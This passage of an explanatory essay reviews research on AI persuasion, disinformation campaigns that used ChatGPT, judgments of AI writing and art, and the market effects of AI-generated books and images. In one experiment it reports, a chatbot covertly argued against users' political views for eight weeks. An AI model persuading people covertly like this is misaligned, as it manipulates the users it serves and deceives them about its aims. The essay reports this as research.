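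This is not reassuring when few facts support the model's position, since it can invent more. But the experiments measured agreement with political opinions, not belief in false claims. A participant's agreement could shift by 10 points after hearing nine invented statistics about housing, even if the participant remembered none of them.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 14,779 UK adults and again found that supplying information was among the best strategies for changing opinions. The researchers also asked participants to sign real petitions, and conversations with the models raised the share who did by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Supplying information was the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from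 people who already supported the cause. A campaigner who wants action may therefore gain less from supplying many doubtful facts than one who wants to change minds. The petitions were for genuine causes, such as nuclear disarmament, so the experiments didn't test deception.

### The argument that fears are overblown

The researchers paid these participants, who had agreed to have a conversation, unlike most people who come across a false article. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue on similar grounds that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown.

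They first argue that adding more false stories shouldn't change much. Such stories were already free and plentiful before ChatGPT, yet the average internet user consumes very few of them. A small, active group consumes most of them. Its members typically distrust institutions or hold strong partisan views, and they already find false stories easily. Attention is also limited, and a post has to be seen to mislead anyone.

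Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a more convincing fake still reaches the same small audience. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often just use a real photograph in a false context. AI can also improve reliable news. Suppose a reader sees 2 false items for every 98 true ones. If AI doubles the appeal of the false items and does nothing for the true ones, the reader sees about 4 false items in 100. For the reader to see as many false items as true ones, the false items would need to become 49 times as appealing. Simon and colleagues put the necessary advantage at between 20 and 100 times.

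Drawing level is a strange standard for harm, though. A rise from 2 to 4 percent would double the amount of falsehood people see, and some readers would see much more than the average. Simon, Altay and Mercier also acknowledge that their evidence comes mainly from rich democracies with healthy news media.

Finally, the 2023 essay argues that fitting a message to each reader adds little, and that the main cost is still reaching people. The 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support the first claim, since personalization added less than half a point on average. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) looked back at the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had predicted didn't happen. The 10-point shifts fit less well with the 2023 essay's view that persuasion is difficult, at least for people who stay to the end of the conversation.

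Two other objections don't depend on mass persuasion. Şimşek, in *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, points out that a convincing fake is easy to make and hard to check, so it creates work for journalists even if the public isn't fooled. Şimşek also reports that by December 2025, 24 percent of people were using AI search tools every week. These tools already have an audience, whereas in 2023 it made sense to think of AI as a way to make content that still had to find one.

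The 2023 essay deliberately sets accidental errors aside. It identifies no clear route by which the mistakes of well-meaning users would spread and pose a significant risk to society, and it predicts that news publishers would keep most errors out. The audits of research papers have since shown one route, though not how much harm it does. The essay's argument about demand also doesn't apply to accidental errors. Few people look for conspiracy theories, but a student who buys the psychology book wants a true account of dissonance and gets one that mistakenly includes Milgram.

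### Eight weeks of quiet persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views while they talked to it about whatever they liked. They built a chatbot, which 3,160 registered voters from three US states used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it was relevant. The others kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

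Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the quiet persuasion shifted opinions by about 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21.

The quiet chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of its conversations. Four in ten users never met the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and conversation starters about economics. Having the quiet chatbot raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so the effect per person reached was about

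0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

That is still only a fifth of 0.36. Limited reach therefore accounts for a factor of two in the tenfold gap, and a weaker message for a factor of five. A remark about basic income during a chat about budgeting is much easier to ignore than a debate. Users also rated the quiet chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it, so a company that pushed harder might lose customers.

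Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot restrained instructions and didn't train the model to persuade. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which probably created more openings for persuasion than ordinary use would. The chatbot argued about a policy and wasn't told to lie, so the experiment provides more evidence about a chatbot's reach than about whether false claims mislead people.

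Reach matters because

people misled = people reached × share of them who believe it

An experiment with forced exposure estimates only the share of readers a message convinces, not how many people it reaches. A message that convinces 1 percent of 100,000 readers misleads 1,000 people, while one that convinces 10 percent of 500 readers misleads 50. Paying participants may also inflate the share convinced, because they read to the end and can often guess what the researcher hopes to see. In the open conversation about basic income, participants could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them.

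Forced exposure is less of a problem in experiments on accidental errors, because students also have to read assigned chapters, and people who ask a chatbot a question usually want to read the answer. These experiments are artificial in that participants often can't look anything up, although Reeves's figures suggest that most ChatGPT users don't click links anyway.

### The campaigns of October 2026

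Unlike experiments, real disinformation campaigns have no control group and must find their own audience. OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), that AI could increase the volume of propaganda and improve its translation without solving the problem of getting people to see it. In August 2026, OpenAI described a Russian operation built around a website that copied academic work and misattributed it as part of the deception. The campaign seems to have reached relatively few people.

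On October 8, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). Some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials. The operators also ran a fake research center, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for and produced much of its material themselves.

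Forgery was a small part of what the Russians did with AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they mostly used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors. One report that ChatGPT helped with described how they posed as a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news story about one event prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country. OpenAI thought this was the widest-reaching operation it had come across. It's less clear whether ChatGPT helped with the hoax itself.

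The operators of the Iranian campaign used ChatGPT in two ways, with different results. They generated batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. They also used it to polish long articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles, and one had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

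That mostly supports Simon, Altay and Mercier, since the text spread further when an established outlet carried it. But they treat making content and distributing it as separate problems, and here good prose may have helped with both. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the articles sound authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for a similar Iranian operation a few years ago. One of the fake journalists, however, posted in a section of the US site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without review, so that placement didn't require fooling an editor.

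OpenAI can see only how people use its own products, and it can report only the campaigns it catches. Some of its evidence comes from operatives' reports to their bosses, and the Russian operatives took credit for events they hadn't caused. Official denials and follower counts don't show how many people believed a claim. A denial shows that officials thought the claim was worth answering, and a follower count shows how many people might have seen an article.

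## Experiments on how people judge AI writing and art

Experiments on the quality of AI writing and art either tell participants who made each work or withhold that information, and the two kinds give nearly opposite results.

### What editors mark as slop

For their taxonomy of slop, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people in writing, language technology, philosophy and related fields to define the word. Only 11 had come across it in connection with AI. The researchers sorted the answers into seven faults under three themes:

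- **Usefulness of the information:** the text has too little content for its length (density) or strays from the subject (relevance).
- **Quality of the information:** the text makes false claims (factuality), or has a slant where it shouldn't or no point of view where it needs one (bias).
- **Style:** the text repeats itself or follows a template (structure), is badly organized (coherence), or is wordy, unnatural or too formal (tone).

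Here is an invented paragraph for the psychology book:

> Cognitive dissonance is a powerful idea that has changed how we think about thinking. Stanley Milgram's theory reminds us that the mind is complex. Throughout history, people have held conflicting beliefs about religion, politics and love. In today's fast-moving world, understanding our conflicting beliefs has never been more important.

| Fault | Where it appears |
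| --- | --- |
| Density | Four sentences contain one specific fact that a reader could look up |
| Factuality | That fact, Milgram's name, is wrong |
| Relevance | The list of religion, politics and love doesn't explain dissonance |
| Structure | "Conflicting beliefs" appears twice, and the last sentence would suit a book on almost anything |
| Tone | "Powerful" and "never been more important" promise more than the paragraph delivers |

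Changing Milgram to Festinger would fix one fault and leave the other four.

Three professional copy editors then applied the taxonomy to news articles and short answers to search questions. Human journalists wrote some of the articles. The editors read each text, decided whether it was slop, and then highlighted the faulty passages. All three worked on the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so Shaib and colleagues could compare their judgments.

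Between 64 and 80 percent of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's, depending on the pair. For the verdicts on whole texts, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what guessing would produce. The editors called about 36 percent of texts slop. Two people who did that at random would agree on

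0.36² + 0.64² ≈ 0.54

of the texts. The three pairs of editors had kappas of −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11, so the best pair agreed on roughly 59 texts in 100 and the worst on about 48. Gwet's AC₁, a statistic that copes better when one answer is much more common than the other, ranged from 0.07 to 0.21, which is still low.

The contrast is probably smaller than it looks, because the overlap figure isn't corrected for chance. Editors who highlight a lot of text will often overlap by chance. Still, texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to get the slop label (a correlation of 0.63), so the verdicts weren't arbitrary. The editors may have noticed similar faults but weighed them differently. Differences in strictness alone wouldn't explain the result, because the stricter editor would then reject everything the lenient one rejected, and kappa would be clearly positive.

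The editors' agreement also varied with the type of fault, from good for factual errors (an AC₁ of 0.75) to poor for tone (0.24) and structure (0.15). For example, all three editors marked a passage in which an article misattributed a quotation about climate change to a Princeton scientist.

Shaib and colleagues gave three AI models, including GPT-5, the same instructions as the editors. The models labeled only 3 to 8 percent of texts as slop, and their agreement with the editors was close to zero. But the editors hardly agreed with one another, so no model could have matched all of them.

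An estimate such as "30 percent of new e-books are slop" would depend heavily on who judged the books. Many experiments avoid this problem by asking people which of two works is better, or by having many people rate each work.

### Blind comparisons of writing

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published experiments with poems written by ChatGPT using GPT-3.5. People judged the AI poems to be human work more often than they did poems by famous poets. In the second experiment, people rated ten poems on 14 qualities. Five were by poets from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and five were ChatGPT's imitations of other poets. Chen, Zhu and Zheng reanalyzed the data in *Beauty Is Human* (2026) and found that the 230 people who didn't know who wrote the poems gave the AI poems higher ratings.

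Porter and Machery suggested that simple poems are easier for non-experts to enjoy, and that readers mistook the difficulty of the human poems for machine-made incoherence. The model is now several generations old, but if this explanation is right, a better one wasn't needed, because it was enough for readers to prefer poems easier than T. S. Eliot's.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared experts with general readers. Twenty-eight writers trained in leading US master's programs in creative writing wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. For 30 of the authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on each author's complete works.

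The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers did not see their own passages. The table shows roughly what percentage of the time they chose the AI passage.

| Readers and question | Prompted models | Fine-tuned ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained writers, quality | 27 | 58 |
| Trained writers, match to the author's style | 29 | 74 |
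| General readers, quality | 57 | 70 |
| General readers, match to the author's style | 51 | 80 |

The published results are mostly odds ratios, which look more dramatic. If *p* is the share of comparisons that the AI passage wins, the odds ratio here works out as

OR = (*p* / (1 − *p*))²

because it divides the AI passage's odds of winning by the human passage's odds. A win rate of 70 percent becomes an odds ratio of about 5.4. The "prompted" column converts the published ratios back into percentages.

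Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, report that experts preferred human writing in 82.7 percent of cases with prompting and AI writing in 62 percent after fine-tuning. These figures look more decisive than the 73 and 58 percent in the table, but they are what a majority vote of three such judges would produce:

0.735³ + 3 × 0.735² × 0.265 ≈ 0.827

The two papers therefore probably describe the same judgments in different ways. In interviews, the writers said that preferring the AI passages had made them less confident in their taste.

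Fine-tuning seems to have worked partly by removing clichés. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers tended to reject passages that an AI detector flagged, while the general readers didn't mind them. The detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. General readers hardly agreed with one another about the quality of the prompted passages (a kappa of 0.08, against 0.41 for the trained writers), so their 57 percent average doesn't reflect a shared taste.

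The contest favored the fine-tuned model in one respect, because the humans had to imitate another writer's voice and the model had just been trained on everything that writer had published. A win is important to Atwood because it shows that the model could write a convincing page in her style, but it doesn't show that the model could develop a voice other people would want to imitate.

### Blind comparisons of pictures

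van Hees et al. (2023), in *Human Perception of Art in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, paired 50 lesser-known works by famous artists with 50 images in similar styles from the image generator DALL·E 2. They asked 127 people which picture in each pair they liked more, without mentioning AI, and the viewers tended to prefer the generated images.

In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked whether a human had made each one. Chen and colleagues analyzed the answers of 11,123 people. The median score was 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. AI pictures made up 55.6 percent of people's favorites, slightly more than their 52 percent share of the test, and six of the ten most popular pictures were AI-generated.

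The organizer had collected AI pictures from people who make AI art and removed any with obvious defects, such as malformed hands. The result is good evidence that selected AI pictures can compete with well-regarded human ones, but little evidence about the average picture that someone generates and uploads. The participants were also readers of one blog, who aren't typical of the public.

AI-generated images have become harder to spot. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults recognized about 71 percent of images from early versions of Midjourney, but only 54 percent of images from models released since 2025.

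Chen and colleagues also found that people tend to think a human made their favorite picture. They thought so for about 77 percent of their favorites, while other people thought so about 55 percent of the time for the same pictures. Among those with the lowest opinion of AI art, 47 percent chose an AI picture as their favorite, and 80 percent of those people believed a human had made it.

### What a label changes

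Researchers show the same work to different people under different labels to learn how people respond when they know that AI made something, which blind tests can't show. In a 2020 experiment by Martin Ragot and colleagues, 565 people rated paintings by humans and by AI for liking, beauty, novelty and meaning. The researchers told one group that humans had made the paintings and told the other that AI had. The first group gave higher ratings.

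Knowing that AI was involved has a consistent but usually small negative effect on how people judge art. In *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art*, a meta-analysis published in November 2025, de Rooij pooled 94 results from 27 studies on emotional responses and judgments such as liking, and found a small negative effect. PsyPost's *Bias against AI art is so deep it changes how viewers perceive* reports that older participants reacted more strongly.

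Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments on writing with 27,000 people between March 2023 and June 2024. The texts came from ChatGPT, and the researchers varied only what they told participants about who wrote them. An AI label lowered ratings by 6.2 percent on average, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. The researchers tried poems and prose, first and third person, and robots and aliens as characters, but none of these changes reliably reduced the penalty, PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports.

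Labeling writing as AI-generated can lower its ratings, even when readers would otherwise prefer it. In a 2026 study by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, nearly 2,000 people read short stories that were labeled, sometimes falsely, as written by a human or by AI. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that readers couldn't distinguish AI stories from human ones, and that they gave the highest ratings to AI stories labeled as human. A publisher who looked only at those ratings would have a commercial reason to use AI without disclosing it.

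People may still read stories that they rate lower. In an experiment described in *People say they prefer stories written by humans over AI-generated works* (Johnson, 2025), people were willing to spend as much time and money on a story labeled as AI-written as on one labeled as human-written. But one story in an experiment costs very little, and sales records are better evidence of what people buy.

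### Trust in the person who discloses

In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants and found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. The explanation that best fitted the data was that people saw using AI as a less legitimate, or proper, way of working. Changing the wording of the disclosure or making it mandatory didn't prevent the loss of trust.

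The penalty was smaller, but still there, among people who like new technology. Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust when a third party exposed the AI use than when the user admitted it. Suppose that disclosure costs a writer 10 points of trust and exposure costs 15. If *q* is the chance of exposure, hiding the AI use is cheaper on average when

15 × *q* < 10

that is, when the chance is below two in three. These numbers are invented, but if AI use is hard to prove, concealment could pay even though getting caught is worse than confessing. Publishers that want honest answers have to change either the cost of disclosure or the chance of exposure.

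Researchers at the University of Arizona don't know whether the penalty for disclosing AI use will last, but their *Being honest about using AI* suggests that disclosure may seem less suspicious as AI becomes more common and reliable. Most of the experiments on labels also date from before 2025, and people were less familiar with AI-generated books and pictures then.

### Prejudice, or something people value

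One interpretation of the gap between blind and labeled ratings is that it shows prejudice, because the same work should get the same rating. *Defending humankind* takes roughly this view. Across four experiments with 1,708 participants, it reports that an AI label made the same artwork seem less creative, and people then felt less awe. It attributes this to a wish to see humans as special, a belief that creative machines threaten.

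On the second reading, the label gives people information they reasonably care about. Covering 26 miles in just over two hours is a great achievement for a runner but not for a driver, and judging the two differently isn't prejudice. Dillion, Hester and colleagues (2026), in *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity*, found across six studies that art seems more authentic when it appears to reveal its creator's experience, emotions and intentions. Someone who valued a poem about grief as contact with a person who had grieved may lose that when they learn a program wrote it.

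One way to test these readings is to look at which ratings fall. Effort and intention can reasonably affect how skillful a painting seems or what someone would pay for it, but not how colorful it is.

In *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, labeling art as AI-made affected judgments of skill and monetary value more than judgments of complexity and emotional intensity. The effects were smaller when people didn't have to compare human and AI work directly.

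Other results are hard to defend as judgments about effort. PsyPost reports that de Rooij's meta-analysis found effects on how colorful or vivid a picture looks, although only six studies covered such basic perceptions. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) reports that when raters learned that ChatGPT had generated content for an essay or story, they gave lower scores on all five measures, including vocabulary and grammar, even though correct grammar doesn't depend on who wrote the text. This may not all be hostility to AI, since raters who lose interest in a text may give it lower marks on every measure.

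If readers care about effort, the penalty for AI writing should shrink when a person does more of the work. Berg and colleagues tried describing the writing as a collaboration between a person and AI, which didn't reliably reduce the penalty. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because "collaboration" could mean a year of revision or one prompt.

The gap in ratings could also arise because people favor human work without penalizing AI work. Zhang and Gosline (2023) argue for this explanation for persuasive content, such as advertising, in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*. If they are right, "bias against AI" is a misleading description, though favoritism can be just as unfair to those who don't receive it.

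In Chen and colleagues' data, attitudes to AI seem to explain part of people's tendency to think a human made their favorite picture. After controlling for differences between pictures and between people, those with the lowest opinion of AI art were 24.8 percentage points more likely to say a human made a picture if it was their favorite. The difference was still 16.6 points among those with the highest opinion. People who like AI art also seem to associate pictures they find moving with a human maker, so dislike of AI can't be the whole explanation.

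Both readings are probably right about different ratings. It is a mistake to mark down correct grammar because a chatbot wrote it, but buyers are entitled to prefer paintings that someone labored over and to pay less for others. On that view, a seller who hides AI use may deprive buyers of information they want, even if they can't see any difference in the painting.

### Whole books and many similar ones

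Most of these experiments used short pieces. A 450-word passage is less than half a percent of a 100,000-word novel. Readers can judge its sentence rhythm, imagery and tone, but not whether a novel's plot holds together or its characters stay consistent from chapter to chapter. Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledged that the models of the time couldn't sustain long fiction automatically, though they expected this to change. Their median cost of $81 per author covered fine-tuning and generation, but not the human work of turning passages into a publishable book.

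Comparing two passages also can't show how much AI texts resemble one another. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reviews research on this, including a 2025 study in which AI stories kept reusing plot elements, while human plots rarely recurred. Other studies in the review found less variety among AI texts than among human ones, and texts from larger models were sometimes less varied than those from smaller models.

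Suppose a reader would give an AI story 7 points and a human one 6, reading either for the first time. The AI story wins every blind test. Now suppose that the reader gets through ten of each. The human stories differ, so they are worth 60 points in total. The AI stories share a plot, and each is worth a point less than the one before:

7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 28

The numbers are invented, and a writer could avoid much of the loss by giving the model varied plots. But a reader can reasonably prefer the AI story in the experiment and still complain about a shop full of them. Researchers would have to give people several whole books from the same model and see how many they finish to measure that.

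## Sales and submission records

Participants in these experiments judged works researchers had picked for them, while buyers choose from millions of titles and spend their own money. But few authors say they used AI, so researchers usually have to run books through an AI detector before comparing sales.

### Genre fiction on Amazon

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) covers 14,419 self-published ebooks in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, published between January 2023 and March 2026. None disclosed whether they contained AI text. One of the Big Five publishers supplied daily Amazon sales up to June 2026. The researchers excluded books that had hardly sold and sampled the rest at random within each genre.

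A detector called Pangram divided each book into short passages and labeled them. The researchers counted every passage that it didn't label as human-written as AI text, so the count may include passages that a person wrote and AI revised. They called the AI text "substantial" if it made up more than 25 percent of a book's passages. The table gives each group's percentage of titles, sales and revenue, counting pre-orders and the first 90 days after release.

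| AI text in the book | Titles | Copies sold | Revenue | Best-selling 5 percent of titles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 62.9 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 73 |
| Light (up to 25 percent) | 17.1 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 17 |
| Substantial (over 25 percent) | 20.0 | 12.1 | 11.3 | 10 |

On average, a book with substantial AI text sold about half as many copies as one with none. The 25 percent cutoff is arbitrary, but moving it doesn't change the pattern. With a cutoff of 50 percent, for example, the AI group has 15.0 percent of titles and 7.9 percent of sales. The light group is the least reliable, because a single false positive among a novel's many passages is enough to put a human-written book there.

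The 12.1 percent is an average over more than three years. Books with substantial AI text had almost no sales in early 2023, but accounted for about 20 percent of sales by the second quarter of 2026.

### Working out the dilution

Between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026, the number of books in the sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold. Quarterly revenue grew only 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling book changed by a factor of

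8.9 / 19.2 ≈ 0.46

which is a fall of 54 percent. Copies sold grew 7.3-fold, less than revenue did, so the average price of a copy rose by about a fifth. Lower prices therefore don't explain the fall.

But the way the sample was built would produce a fall like this even in a market that never changed. It contains only books released since January 2023, so every book in the first quarter was new, while most of those in 2026 were months or years old. Suppose that 100 books come out every quarter, and that each earns 100 in its first quarter and 20 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 books earn 10,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 books earn

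100 × 100 + 1,200 × 20 = 34,000

The number of books that sell has grown 13-fold, while total revenue has grown 3.4-fold. Revenue per book has therefore fallen to about 26% of its earlier level, although new books do exactly as well as before.

Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem in a second comparison, which covers the same launch period for every book: pre-orders plus 90 days. Revenue per selling book rose for books released in 2024 but fell below its 2023 level for those released in 2025. Between 2023 and 2025 it fell in six of the eight genres. New weak sellers can also lower the average without anyone else earning less, so the researchers looked separately at books with no AI text. Revenue per book for these books fell in seven of the eight genres.

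This is the best evidence of dilution in the study, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. Readers may have spent less on these genres for other reasons, or moved to other authors or formats. Chakrabarty and colleagues reply that revenue per book rose by 35 percent for fantasy, supernatural and horror books with no AI text. AI text reached this genre group latest and least, and a market-wide decline should have affected it too. But this is only one group, and fantasy could have become more popular for reasons unrelated to AI.

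The study's evidence about bestseller rankings is weaker. Books without AI text held about 88 percent of the top 25 places in the genres and months with the least AI text, and about 63 percent in those with the most. Some of that difference would appear even if ranks were random, because AI books that made up 30 percent of a genre would then hold about 30 percent of the places. The rankings also cover only the sampled books, so a book in this top 25 may not have been in Amazon's.

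Books with no AI text had a smaller lead in genres where more titles belonged to Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service. This may be because subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown book, so they lose less if it is bad.

The results matter in court because AI companies defend training on copyrighted books as fair use, a US rule that allows some copying without the copyright holder's permission. Judges consider how the copying affects the market for the original works. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Chhabria suggested that market dilution could decide such cases but found no adequate evidence of it in that one. Chakrabarty and colleagues write that their study documents a "depressive effect" on sales of human-authored books, but also describe their comparisons as associational, which fits their data better.

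### Counting every new ebook

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, covered all 30 of Amazon's ebook categories, including nonfiction. They used Amazon's search pages to count new English-language ebooks and ran Pangram on 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles. They also estimated AI's share without a detector, by assuming that all growth since 2022 came from AI:

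AI share = (releases now − releases in 2022) / releases now

There were 1.29 million releases in 2022. Applying the formula to the annual totals gives the last column of this table.

| Year | New ebooks | AI share found by the detector | AI share implied by growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 27% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 30% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 58% |

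Both methods could be wrong, but they would have to be wrong by similar amounts, so detector errors are unlikely to account for most of the increase.

The 2025 share is much higher than the 20 percent in the genre fiction study. Chakrabarty and colleagues averaged over several years and excluded books that hardly sold, and AI text is more common in some kinds of nonfiction, especially travel. Short previews would tend to make the share too low, because they miss AI text in later chapters. They also don't show whether AI wrote only the introduction or the whole book.

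Reimers and Waldfogel didn't have sales figures for these books, so they relied instead on the number of customer ratings, adjusted for how long each book had been on sale. Books with AI text received an estimated 61 percent fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also had lower star ratings and worse sales ranks. When the researchers compared books by the same author, a little over a third of the gap in the number of ratings remained, so much of it came from differences in which writers used AI.

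Both teams found that AI books sell less on average and that the gap is shrinking, but they disagree about why. In the genre fiction study, earnings from books with no AI text fell toward those of books with AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel found that human-written books held steady while AI books improved. Both results could be right, because the two studies cover different books and ratings are only a rough guide to sales.

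Reimers and Waldfogel also conclude that AI has not displaced established authors, because those who were publishing before 2023 have since released more books. But authors can publish more books and still earn less. For example, an author who went from publishing two books a year that earned 1,000 each to three that earned 600 each would see their annual income fall from 2,000 to 1,800.

Readers appear to have gained a little from AI books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that these books raised consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, by about 7 percent in 2025. The estimate ranges from 3 to 10 percent, depending on how readily readers swap one book for another. Even 10 percent is small for a year in which more than half of new books contained AI text. Reimers and Waldfogel compared the market with and without AI books, assuming that the human-written books would have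 been the same in both cases. The gain will be smaller if falling income eventually drives human authors away.

### A writer with 21 names

Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times report from February 2026 about a romance writer known as Coral Hart, who reportedly released more than 200 novels under 21 pen names in one year, or more than one every two days. The books sold about 50,000 copies in total, an average of roughly 250 each. Few novelists could live on 250 sales of a book that took a year to write, but a writer who releases a book every two days needs far fewer sales per book.

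Sales records would list this writer as 21 separate authors with about ten books each. Chakrabarty and colleagues counted authors by the name on the book, so their counts probably understate how much the busiest producers publish.

Most writers who try AI don't seem to publish more often afterwards. Of the 824 author names that researchers followed after a first book with substantial AI text, 311 published more per month than before. Writers also don't need hundreds of titles to succeed commercially. Eight AI-heavy books by the highest-earning name brought in $1.7 million in a year, before Amazon took its share. The best-selling title sold 80,431 copies.

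### Whether sales measure quality

Reimers and Waldfogel define quality as whatever makes people buy a book. This definition is convenient for estimating what buyers gain, but it counts the effects of the cover, price and advertising as quality, and it is a poor measure of accuracy. A popular psychology book that wrongly credits Stanley Milgram with dissonance theory could sell as well as one that credits Leon Festinger. The number of new self-help titles grew more than fivefold between the busiest months of 2022 and 2025.

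People buy a book before they have read most of it. If they can't tell that it contains AI text, their purchase doesn't show that they are happy with AI text. They might not have bought the book if it had been labeled as containing it.

Popular books can also be unoriginal. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five Google Books volumes and nowhere in a huge sample of web text. Such phrases covered 41.6 percent of the text in top-selling AI-heavy books and 37.2 percent in top sellers with no AI text, but only 19.1 percent in novels that had won or been nominated for literary awards. Among the AI-heavy books, those with more of these phrases earned more. The overlap doesn't prove that anyone copied a particular book, and the figure for human-written bestsellers suggests that much of it is typical of popular genre fiction.

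### An image market with labels

Stock-image sites sell pictures to buyers such as journalists and businesses. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large site that announced in December 2022 that it would accept AI-generated images. Sellers had to label these images, and the site could suspend anyone who lied, so the researchers didn't need a detector to identify them. The site charged the same price for every picture and continued to ban AI images of real brands.

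That ban gave the researchers a comparison group. A search for "tennis ball" could now return AI images, while a search for Starbucks mostly returned pictures from the part of the site where AI was forbidden. They estimated

effect of AI = change where AI was allowed − change where it was banned

which removes anything that affected both parts of the site equally. The estimate could still be too large if photographers moved from ordinary subjects to branded ones to escape the competition.

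*Generative AI & Creative Goods* (Goldberg, 2026), a newer version of the work, reports that the number of new images rose by 136 percent and total sales by 82 percent. Sales of non-AI images fell by 28 percent, and the number of active artists making them by 29 percent. For every 100 sales that would have happened without AI, there were therefore about 182, with 72 of non-AI images and 110 of AI images.

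The 2025 version had put the rise in total sales at only 39 percent, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers also knew only whether an image had ever sold by certain dates, not how many times. This is a reasonable substitute for full sales records because most stock images never sell and few sell repeatedly.

Buyers paid the same prices but bought more pictures, which suggests that they found more of what they wanted. Goldberg reports that average quality rose by 10 percent, measured by which kinds of images sold before AI arrived. Quality also rose slightly among non-AI images, probably because weaker artists had left. But AI images clustered around similar features, which may limit their value to buyers. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, quotes Goldberg as saying "I'm not sure" about whether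 squeezing out less competitive artists is bad.

These buyers could see the labels and filter out AI images, and many bought them anyway, so hidden AI use can't explain the artists' losses, though it might in a market for lemons. The result is better evidence of dilution than the book studies, because parts of the site stayed closed to AI. But it may not apply to novels, since someone who needs a picture for a web page may care less about who made it than a reader of novels does.

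Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, found a similar loss on Pixiv, a site for anime- and manga-style art. After a major image generator launched, illustrators who hadn't made AI their main tool posted less, and viewers bookmarked fewer of their pictures. Comic artists were less affected, apparently because a comic needs a consistent style across its pictures.

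### AI text in newspapers

Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2 percent as AI-generated and 3.9 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined share was 9.3 percent at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7 percent at larger ones. Weather reports had the most AI text, though some may come from templates that readers wouldn't object to.

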